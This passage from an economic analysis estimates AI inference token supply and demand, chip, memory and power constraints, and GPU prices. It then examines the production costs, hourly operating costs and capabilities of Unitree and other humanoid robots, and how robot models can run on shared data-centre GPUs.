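| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 125,000 | $0.26 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10,400 | $3.13 |

The shortest prompt is close in length to the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The middle one is typical of coding agents, and the longest represents an agent far into a long session.

The longest prompt has 16 times as many input tokens as the shortest, but output falls 40-fold, mainly because of attention. The time needed to pass tokens through the weights grows in proportion to the prompt's length, from 0.7 to about 11 milliseconds per user. But attention relates every token to all the earlier ones, so a prompt 16 times as long needs about 256 times as much attention computation, which raises the time for that part from 0.3 to roughly 75 milliseconds.

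The costs in the table are far below what customers pay. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2.6, charges $4 per million output tokens, 50 times the 8 cents in the first row. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, its servers must be much less productive than these figures imply, perhaps because they use older chips, serve fewer users at once or handle longer prompts.

For agents, the estimate for long prompts may be too low. Epoch AI treats each request as new, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens each time. A cache can avoid most of that work, as it did for the 100-step agent above.

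Caching makes memory the main constraint instead of calculation. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes, by Epoch AI's formula. A GB200 rack can hold about 2,900 of these caches alongside the model, and each one takes up space even while its agent is waiting for a test to finish. SemiAnalysis found that long conversations strain HBM so much that operators have to move some caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives.

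Agents now account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter. They use 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, according to Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI compared its supply figures with several rough measures of demand. Google said it was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. The newsletter Exponential View estimates the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures probably include prompts, while the supply figures count only output. If eight out of nine tokens are from prompts, world demand is about 560 million output tokens a second, or about 3% of what the racks could produce with short prompts.

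Software engineers could need much more than that. Some engineers at Apple are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 and the accompanying input. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day. If all of those daily users matched Meta's average or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, that is between 40% of the supply and eight times the supply.

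The growth rates differ more. Google's traffic and Exponential View's world total both grew about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with total calculating speed. Memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but calculating speed would eventually limit the supply of tokens.

At these rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 2.9 each year. If engineers needed 4 billion tokens a second and the racks could supply 20 billion, the surplus would last about 18 months. With 25,000-token prompts and a supply of 6 billion tokens a second, it would last four to five months.

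Epoch AI calls its estimates "highly uncertain", for good reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows which models produce these tokens, and the tenfold growth could come mostly from small models, which need far less computing per token than large ones. The price of a fixed capability has also been falling about 13-fold a year, and some of the growth in use must be a response to that.

The supply figures leave out the 60% of computing power that is not in GB200 or GB300 racks, which biases them downward. They are also biased upward by the assumption that every rack spends all its time on inference, although companies need many racks for training and research.

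Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive if demand outgrows supply. Programmers and other users who gain a lot from the best models would pay the higher price. Everyone else would use smaller models but might not feel worse off, since small models match what the largest could do a year or so earlier.

### From tokens to agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the chips could run at once. They started with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part in shortest supply, and calculated how many GB300s or similar chips the industry could make with the HBM expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that by the number of agents one GB300 can serve. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

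With the most capable models of October 2026, these agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job, so this is equivalent to roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion.

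The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the low end of the frontier estimate exceeds their total working hours. But the estimate does not adjust for how fast agents work or how often they fail. It also assumes that every chip is in a working data centre and running agents. Such estimates can be very uncertain. In an older one, from 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company with OpenAI's hardware could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

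Li and Bye also calculated what customers would have to pay. If companies used only 20% of this computing power to serve customers, at current prices, they would take in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that revenue by the agents' hours gives a price between $9 and $92 an hour, depending on how the ends of the two ranges are paired. This is above the $3.73 for the example of a cached coding agent and overlaps with the estimate of at least $38 for OpenAI's researchers.

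The revenue of the leading AI companies has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate it would reach around $1 trillion by the end of 2027, less than half of even the lower figure. Li and Bye therefore warn of a possible glut of agents, while Epoch AI's May article warned of a shortage.

The two warnings measure demand differently. The May article counts tokens, whose use has grown about tenfold a year, and Li and Bye count dollars. If token use grows tenfold a year and revenue grows fivefold, the average price of a token halves each year. Chips could then stay in heavy use while their owners earn much less than today's prices would suggest. Whether that counts as a shortage or a glut depends mostly on how much people will pay for an hour of an agent's work in 2027.

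### Why agent capacity grows faster than computing power

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a new measure of the world's capacity to run AI agents. That capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of computing power could therefore serve about 77% more agents than a year before.

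Raw computing power is how many calculations chips can do per second. The new measure in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. According to the formulas for the GB200 rack, doubling its memory bandwidth alone would not change its rating in H100-equivalents, but it would cut the time for a batch of 100 users from 0.92 seconds to 0.46, so the rack would produce twice as many tokens. The rack would also reach its maximum output with about 350 users instead of 869, which helps when prompts are long and the rack has room for fewer users.

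Memory has improved faster than calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Faster connections between chips also help, because they let more chips share the work of loading a model. If 72 GPUs split Kimi K2.6, each loads about 7 gigabytes per token, compared with 63 gigabytes if eight GPUs split it.

Number formats may also contribute. Epoch AI measures raw computing power with 8-bit numbers, but companies often run finished models with 4-bit numbers. A chip that handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit numbers can serve more agents than its 8-bit rating implies.

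Published growth rates for AI chips are easy to confuse because they measure different things. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* looks at chips sold each quarter, while Epoch AI's 3.3-fold figure covers all chips in existence.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total computing power, year to the November 2026 estimate | 2.6-fold |
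| Total computing power, average since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4.0- to 4.5-fold |
| Capacity to run agents, year to the November 2026 estimate | 4.6-fold |
| Tokens processed, Google and worldwide | about 10-fold |

The 4.6-fold figure makes a shortage somewhat less likely than the May article suggested. If demand grows tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would rise by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9, and the surplus would last about two years instead of 18 months.

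### What limits the supply of chips

In 2025, memory and packaging limited AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of its capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins memory and logic dies. They used only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies, and most of the rest went into other products, such as phones.

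The difference affects how quickly each supply can grow. AI companies could outbid phone makers for advanced logic, and in principle get eight times as much without any new factories. They cannot do this for HBM or packaging because they already buy nearly all of the supply, so any increase has to come from new production lines.

Packaging capacity has grown quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that runs almost all of it, could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. That rose to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Growth slowed from around 2.6-fold in 2024 to less than twofold in 2025. Computing power can grow faster than the number of wafers because chips also improve.

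SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI reports that in December 2025 a Micron executive described "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. The same companies make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand from AI pushed up the price of that memory too.

The supply of logic chips could become the limit later. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers, and robots with onboard chips may one day add to the demand for them. A new factory for these wafers needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features of a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

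Some companies have still expanded very fast. The computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful design.

Finished chips also need electricity and a building. By late 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of the state of New York. Chips do about 40% more calculations per watt each year, but if the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity they need still grows about 1.8-fold. Artificial Analysis now tests how many agents a system can serve per megawatt, because power increasingly limits the size of data centres.

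Construction also takes time. The first 16 buildings at New Carlisle took about 22 months from foundations to operation. A company that decides in December 2026 that it needs a similar site will probably not have it before late 2028. Even chips that have been sold may not be running yet. The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were in operation.

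The last limit is money. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It already takes up most of the operating profit of the large cloud companies. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the companies can add about 2.2 times as much computing power each year as the year before. But spending cannot grow by 70% a year for long. After five more years it would be over $14 trillion, about 14% of today's world output, which only a much larger economy could pay for.

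An individual company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation. Suppose they have 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would use about 40% of the total after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they could expand only as fast as chip production allowed.

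### Signs of shortage in 2026

The clearest evidence of a shortage is that the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when companies were already struggling to find any chips to rent. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones come out, so even a steady price would have been a sign of strong demand.

A 30% increase is small compared with the fall in the price of a given level of capability, and users may hardly notice it in the price per task. They are more likely to run into usage limits. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. This makes sense for a company that cannot get more chips quickly, because a chip costs as much when it is idle at night as when it is busy in the afternoon.

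Anthropic also agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.70 an hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but it could still be well above the $1.63 an hour that a GPU costs its owner in the earlier example. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

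Less direct evidence from the autumn supports the same conclusion. In October, Downing described a worsening memory shortage, with AI agents' caches adding to it. In November, Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reported that demand still exceeded supply, and that the leaders of most major AI companies had said publicly that they wanted more chips than they could get.

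## A mass-produced humanoid robot: Unitree

While GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, the price of a humanoid robot's body was falling. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, did much to lower it. Unitree started with four-legged robots, sold its first humanoids in 2023 and listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026. To list, it had to publish audited accounts, which show what its humanoids cost to make and what they sell for.

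### Price and production cost

Unitree's share prospectus (2026) gives the sales, revenue and production costs of its humanoids. The table shows averages per robot, converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, roughly the mid-2026 rate.

| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 410 | 3,551 |
| Average price | 593,400 yuan ($87,300) | 260,700 yuan ($38,300) | 167,600 yuan ($24,600) |
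| Gross margin | 87.7% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Average production cost | 73,200 yuan ($10,800) | 82,300 yuan ($12,100) | 62,200 yuan ($9,100) |

Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so the cost in 2025 was:

> 167,600 yuan × (1 − 0.629) = 62,200 yuan

The cost table in the prospectus gives the same answer, with 220.8 million yuan for 3,551 robots.

From 2023 to 2025 the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, but their production cost fell only 15%. The five sold in 2023 were full-size H1s, and humanoids were so scarce that Unitree could charge eight times what an H1 cost to make. The company warns against comparing those sales with later ones. In May 2024 it launched the G1, a smaller robot with a lower price, production cost and margin, which soon became its best seller. Much of the fall in the average price therefore reflects the change of model, though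 Unitree also cut its prices in 2025.

The price of a single model is better evidence. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) report in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, written for SemiAnalysis, that Unitree cut one model's pre-tax price from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months. They have heard of some deals well under $20,000.

The average production cost of Unitree's four-legged robots also fell, from about 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in 2025, while sales rose roughly tenfold. The mix of four-legged models changed too, but their cost fell much more than that of the humanoids, which share some of the same parts.

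The average humanoid price could soon drop again if sales shift to another cheaper model. In July 2025 Unitree launched the R1, which weighs about 25 kilograms and starts at 39,900 yuan ($5,900), according to SMM's *Unitree Technology releases its third humanoid robot, UnitreeR1* (2025). That is less than Unitree's average cost of making a humanoid that year. If the R1 sells well, the average price will fall even without a cut to the G1's price.

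Per-robot figures for all of 2025 are slightly lower than those for the first nine months. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids, and Shen's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts* (2026) reports that it delivered more than 5,500. If both figures cover the same robots, the average price was about 158,000 yuan. Zheng's *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (2026) gives a margin of 63.18% for the year, which at that price implies a production cost of about 58,000 yuan, or $8,500.

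A 63% margin on humanoids leaves Unitree plenty of room to cut prices, and competition is already reducing that margin. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) calculates that Unitree's gross margin across all products fell from 58% to 51% over the first three quarters of 2026. If the margin on humanoids fell to 50%, a robot that costs $9,100 to make would sell for $18,200.

### The parts of a cheap body

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the materials for a G1 cost $8,976, based on its design and the prices component makers gave them. The estimate from Unitree's prospectus is lower. Materials made up 80% of the company's production costs across all products in 2025, which would be about $7,300 of a $9,100 production cost. Labour would add about $700 and factory overheads $1,100. The gap between the two estimates for materials is not surprising, since Unitree reports that materials take a larger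 share of the cost of its humanoids than of its other products.

Actuators, the motorised joints that move the limbs, account for 50% to 70% of a humanoid's bill of materials. For the G1, that would be $4,500 to $6,300, leaving $2,700 to $4,500 for the battery, sensors, computing board, frame and everything else. Unitree sells dexterous hands separately.

Unitree's purchases across all its products give a rough idea of the rest. In 2025, mechanical parts made up 48% of spending on materials, electronic components such as chips and circuit boards 25%, and electrical materials such as batteries and wiring 22%.

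The G1 is cheap largely because of its actuator design. Each actuator combines a motor with a reducer, a gearbox that trades the motor's speed for force. Many humanoid makers pair a small motor with a reducer that multiplies its force 30 to 200 times. Unitree instead uses a bigger motor and a simple reducer that multiplies the force less than 20 times. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate the saving at up to 80%, because many suppliers can cut these gears on ordinary machines, while the more precise reducers take about 13 manufacturing steps. Unitree also makes its own motors, for as little as 30% to 40% of the cost of Western equivalents.

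The drawback is heat. A motor's current rises with the force it supplies, and the heat rises with the square of the current. A motor behind a 10:1 reducer must supply ten times as much force as one behind a 100:1 reducer, so if the motors were identical, it would produce 100 times as much heat. Bigger motors and better windings reduce the problem but have not solved it.

Early G1s could carry two or three kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes, then needed 30 minutes to an hour to cool down. Current ones can carry five kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes, and operators report breaks of 5 to 10 minutes on light work. The G1 therefore works for only 50% to 67% of a shift. Cheap actuators lower the robot's purchase price but also reduce the working hours over which the buyer can spread that cost.

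### The onboard chip

Nvidia launched the Jetson T5000, a powerful computing module for robots, in August 2025 at $2,999 each for orders of 1,000. The memory shortage has probably made such modules more expensive since then. Smaller Jetson modules have sold for a few hundred dollars. The table compares a $600 module and a $3,000 one with the prices of several robots.

| Robot | Price | Share for a $600 module | Share for a $3,000 module |
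|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | $5,900 | 10% | 51% |
| Unitree G1, low price | $13,500 | 4% | 22% |
| Unitree G1, higher price | $27,300 | 2% | 11% |
| Figure 03 | $130,000 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Agility Digit | $200,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The best module available is a small expense for the maker of a $130,000 robot, but it would cost Unitree a third as much as all the parts of a G1 combined. To keep its usual margin on the module, Unitree would have to raise the G1's price by about $8,000.

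A small module may be enough for now. This year Unitree released UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, a model with 6 billion weights trained on about 2,500 hours of data from real robots. It takes up 12 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 3 gigabytes at half a byte, compared with 500 gigabytes for the language model Kimi K2.6. Models much larger than Unitree's would have to run on chips outside the robot.

Developing the models costs Unitree far more than the chips in its robots. Its research spending reached 127 million yuan ($19 million) in the third quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (Hu, 2026) reports that the company attributes the rise mainly to AI models and the computing power for them. Profit fell 17% in the same quarter even though revenue rose 70%.

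Unitree plans to spend 2.02 billion yuan from its share sale on AI models, 1.11 billion on robot bodies and 624 million on a factory, according to Global Times. Spread over the 5,500 humanoids delivered in 2025, the model budget of about $300 million would come to $54,000 per robot, twice the price of a G1. Over 100,000 robots, it would come to $3,000 each, the price of one good computing module.

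### From purchase price to hourly cost

Knuhtsen and colleagues also estimate the hourly cost of using a G1 to move plastic totes in a warehouse, the job that Digit does for GXO. They assume that the robot lasts two years, has no resale value, works two shifts a day and needs a service contract costing 15% of its price each year. They also assume full teleoperation, with a person steering the robot remotely all the time. Their estimate is below the $30 an hour that a human worker costs.

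Two shifts are about 4,000 hours a year. If the G1 has to cool down for half of them, it works 2,000 hours a year, or 4,000 over its life:

> body: $27,300 / 4,000 = $6.83 an hour
>
> service: 15% × $27,300 / 2,000 = $2.05 an hour

The robot therefore costs about $8.90 per working hour. Electricity adds a few cents. If Unitree sold the robot at its production cost, the hourly total would be $3.

That leaves about $21 for the remote operator if the total is to stay below $30. Paying the operator the warehouse worker's $30.50 would raise the total to $39, so it would be cheaper to have that person carry the totes. Cooling breaks make this worse, because an operator with only one robot is idle for half the shift. Teleoperation saves money only if operators earn much less than warehouse workers, perhaps because they live in another country, or if each operator can handle several robots.

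Speed also affects cost. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February report for Epoch AI, finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. The table shows what it would cost for a G1 to do an hour's worth of human work if the robot costs $8.90 an hour and supervisors cost $30.50 an hour and move to another robot whenever one has to cool down.

| Cost of one human hour of work | As fast as a person | Three times slower | Ten times slower |
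|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | $9 | $27 | $89 |
| One supervisor for ten robots | $12 | $36 | $119 |
| One person for each robot | $39 | $118 | $394 |

An unsupervised G1 would match the warehouse worker's cost if it were a little over three times slower than the worker. If it were sold at its production cost, it could be ten times slower. With one supervisor for every ten robots, even a G1 sold at production cost could be no more than five times slower.

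Tote handling is an unusually easy job for a slow robot. The worker spends much of the time waiting for other machines, so working slowly reduces output only a little. Operators of G1s told Knuhtsen and colleagues that their robots keep up with Digit.

Rivière and Denain argue that long hours can make up for low speed, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. A robot 2.5 times slower than a person would then get as much done in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift. Long hours also lower the hourly cost if the robot wears out with age rather than use. But a G1 that spends between a third and half of its time cooling down would work only 10 to 13 hours of a 20-hour day.

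The chip's hourly cost also depends on the robot's working life. A $3,000 module costs 75 cents an hour in a G1 that works 4,000 hours, and 10 cents an hour in a Digit that works the 31,000 hours Agility plans for. The data-centre GPU in the earlier example costs $1.63 an hour, which is a fifth of the G1's hourly cost at today's price but over half of the G1's hourly cost without Unitree's profit.

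### Which jobs robots can do

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks that robots might do without human control. For each one they looked for the best robot of any shape:

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
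| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

The robots already in commercial use were not humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that picks and stows items at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, seems to be faster than a person. Companies use Stretch even though it costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, at least ten times as much as a G1.

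Humanoids were much slower. Figure, an American company, filmed its robot sorting packages for an hour without a cut. It sorted 95% of them correctly but took about four times as long as an average worker. At the G1's hourly cost, a robot that slow would cost $36 to do what a person does in an hour, even without human supervision.

Speed also varies a lot within a task. Robots from Figure and from Physical Intelligence, another American company, took about five times as long as people to fold towels. Physical Intelligence's robot took at least ten times as long to fold jeans, and about 20 times as long to fold a T-shirt that was inside out. It succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items.

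A robot that does only one task can perform much better. DYNA Robotics' machine folded napkins for 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. In a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months.

Rivière and Denain think transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining, is a bigger obstacle than speed. In most demonstrations, the robot has practised one task in one setting, so a buyer with a different kitchen or a different product may have to pay for training again. The Chinese company MindOn had a G1 water plants at half human speed or faster, but the robot spilled water on the floor and sometimes poured it on the leaves.

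Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with the 95% success rate on T-shirts, because a robot can be good at a few tasks it has practised and still fail most others.

These results may soon be out of date. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult tasks admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected that using a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence managed both with more video demonstrations.

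### More expensive humanoids

Agility's Digit costs about seven times as much as a G1 at the higher price, but the difference per working hour is much smaller. The G1 costs $8.90 per hour, which is about a third less than a Digit on Agility's planned schedule ($13) and a little less than half the cost of one that works two shifts ($20). In the estimate, the G1 loses most of its price advantage because it lasts two years instead of five and needs long cooling breaks.

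The two-year life is a cautious guess, because nobody has run large numbers of G1s in warehouses long enough to measure how soon they wear out. If the G1 lasted five years under the same service contract, it would cost $4.80 an hour. If it lasted one year, it would cost $15.70 an hour, more than Digit costs on Agility's schedule.

Digit, the more expensive robot, also comes with a more thorough approach to safety, its own software for working without an operator, and a system for coordinating with the rest of the warehouse. A G1 buyer has to do without these features or pay for them separately. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes Unitree's models as having limited safety features and negligible payload capacity. But even Digit has to work in partly separated areas.

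McKinsey puts the cost of today's humanoid prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 and argues that it must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before they can compete widely with human labour. Unitree sells robots below or near the bottom of that range but has few in factories. McKinsey also lists safety around people, dexterity and battery life as obstacles. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while a working shift lasts eight to twelve.

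Tesla does not sell its humanoid, Optimus, to outside customers. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has talked of an eventual price of $20,000 to $30,000, about what Unitree charges now. 1X prices its household robot, Neo, at $20,000, or $500 a month. If a subscriber's Neo did useful work for four hours a day, each hour would cost about $4.

A slow robot can still be worth having in a home, since nobody has to wait for it. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly $175 visit from a cleaner. To replace the cleaner, it would have to fold laundry and clean reliably, but when they wrote, no robot could clean a whole kitchen.

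### Who buys cheap humanoids

Most of Unitree's customers are not trying to save on labour. Entertainment, research and training-data collection together accounted for more than 60% of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint quoted by Z Finance. Manufacturing accounted for about 13% and warehousing for about 5%.

A university can justify buying a robot that a factory cannot. If a laboratory uses a $27,300 G1 for ten hours a week over two years, the body alone costs about $26 per hour of use. That is a modest expense for a research project, and the robot can be useful for research even if it folds towels more slowly than a person. Nvidia, Apple and Meta have together bought hundreds of G1s for research. A factory, however, will buy a second batch only if the first has lowered its costs.

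Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that up to about 250 Unitree humanoids went into industrial pilots or deployments in 2025, less than 5% of the company's deliveries that year. Most of these robots carry light boxes or items, and people still steer most of them remotely. One company has 30, and several others have five or six.

Knuhtsen and colleagues nevertheless see the research market as a route into factories. They compare Unitree with DJI, the Chinese drone maker, which first sold hobbyists a drone with no camera and ten minutes of flying time, then used the income to build better ones. Sales to laboratories have already paid for the improvements that let a G1 carry a load for 15 minutes instead of three. One weakness of the comparison is that DJI's early customers could fly the drones themselves. A factory that has to hire an operator for each humanoid gains much less from a cheaper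 robot.

Industrial use seems to be growing. AgiBot, Unitree's largest competitor, shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000. Their market shares imply a world total of around 22,500, of which manufacturing and warehousing would have taken about 4,000. Many of these robots are probably still in trials. Hu reports that Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, says humanoid applications are at an early, exploratory stage, and that cost, technology and market acceptance are all holding back large-scale use.

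## Robots whose models run on shared data-centre chips

A humanoid robot's onboard chip runs on the same battery as the motors, which limits the size of the model the chip can run. A typical humanoid stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and draws a few hundred watts in normal motion, according to Chiam and colleagues. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, its most powerful chip for robots, draws 40 to 130 watts. A current Nvidia data-centre GPU draws 1,200 to 1,400 watts, which could be more than the rest of the robot uses, and needs liquid cooling.

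Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on an H100 GPU outside the robot. Nvidia's DreamZero needs two GB200 GPUs to control one robot in real time.

### Planning and acting

Many robot models have two layers. A large planning layer, which updates a few times a second, processes the scene and selects the next task, such as picking up a cup. A small action layer, which updates hundreds of times a second, turns that task into motor commands.

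Suppose a message takes 20 milliseconds to reach a data centre and return. A planning layer that updates every 200 milliseconds can tolerate this delay because the robot follows the old plan until the new one arrives. An action layer that corrects the motors every 5 milliseconds would miss four corrections while waiting. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect planning to move to data centres while fast control and safety checks stay on the robot.

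Action chunks make this division less strict. An action chunk is a sequence of movements that a model predicts all at once, so the robot can carry out one chunk while a distant GPU computes the next. DreamZero predicts 48 movements at a time, enough for 1.6 seconds. The robot still needs its own motor control to follow each chunk, and it may react late if something moves partway through.

Splitting a single model between a robot and a server can make it slower than running the whole model on the robot. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated the timing when a data-centre GPU runs the large part of a model and a Thor on the robot runs the small part that produces the movements. The robot first has to download about 15 megabytes of intermediate results, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. A Thor could run the whole model in 53 milliseconds,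 which is less than the download and the small part would take together. A two-layer robot avoids this problem if the planning layer sends something short, such as a written instruction, or sends its results less often.

### Two kinds of robot model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Physical Intelligence's π0, which predates π0.7, has 2.7 billion weights in three parts. A vision encoder converts three camera images into 768 tokens, and a language model processes them along with about 32 tokens of instructions. A small "action expert" then refines random numbers into 50 movements in ten steps.

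A world action model (WAM) predicts video of what will happen next and derives the robot's movements from it. DreamZero is a WAM built on a video generator with 14 billion weights. It starts from random numbers and refines them into the video and the movements together. After each chunk of video and movements, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video do not accumulate.

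The most advanced robot models have about 5 to 14 billion weights, compared with a trillion for the language model Kimi K2.6. But a WAM is expensive to run for its size, because it has to keep generating video for as long as the robot works. DreamZero needs a new stretch of video at least every 1.6 seconds.

The extra computation seems to help with unfamiliar work. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained DreamZero and several VLAs on the same 500 hours of robot data, then tested them in new places with new objects. On familiar tasks, DreamZero completed 62% of the work on average, compared with 27% for the best VLA. On unfamiliar tasks, such as untying shoelaces, it completed 40%, compared with 16%.

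The researchers work for Nvidia, which makes DreamZero and sells the chips it needs. Their results also give less reason to buy a WAM for a robot that does only one job. After extra training on specific tasks, DreamZero was clearly better than the VLAs at packing fruit but only about as good as them at folding shirts and clearing tables.

### Seven robots on one GPU

At first, DreamZero took 5.7 seconds on one GPU to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds on two GB200s by dividing the calculations between the GPUs, using 4-bit numbers, improving the software and reducing the number of refinement steps from 16 to one. They retrained the model to make a single step work, and call the result DreamZero-Flash.

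In September 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported testing DreamZero on a single B300, one of Nvidia's newest GPUs, with many of the same improvements and a single refinement step. The GPU served the robots one at a time, and each inference gave a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement. A robot would stall if its next chunk of movement took longer than that to arrive.

With seven robots, 99% of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot ran out of movements. Chiam and colleagues concluded that seven was the most one B300 could serve. To keep up, the GPU had to finish an inference every 0.23 seconds on average (1.6 seconds divided by seven).

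The test assumed a 10-millisecond round trip over the network, which requires a GPU close to the robots. A 100-millisecond round trip would not cause stalls, since it would raise the 1.16 seconds to only about 1.25. But a robot could stall if its connection dropped for half a second.

A more serious limitation is that Chiam and colleagues used one refinement step without the Flash retraining, and did not check how well the robots would perform. Ye and colleagues had tested this on a table-clearing task:

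| Version | Refinement steps | Share of task completed | Time per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 4 | 83% | 0.35 s |
| DreamZero | 1 | 52% | 0.15 s |
| DreamZero-Flash | 1 | 74% | 0.15 s |

The shortened procedure could therefore make the robots much worse at their jobs. Retraining would recover most of the loss. Going back to four steps would recover all of it, but each inference would take 2.3 times as long, so a B300 could serve only three robots.

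The robots would also be slow to react. Ye and colleagues aim for a delay below 0.2 seconds, and their two GPUs update one robot's movements about seven times a second. With seven robots per GPU, each may act on a camera image that is more than a second old. This might be acceptable for packing stationary objects but not for picking objects off a moving conveyor. A robot running DreamZero could need anywhere from a seventh of a GPU to two GPUs, depending on how quickly it must react, which is a 14-fold difference in cost.

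### When batching helps

Batching makes language models much cheaper to serve, but for robots it helps only if loading the weights takes longer than the calculations. At two bytes per weight and two calculations per weight for each token, the ratio is simple:

> calculations per byte loaded = 2 × tokens / 2 = tokens

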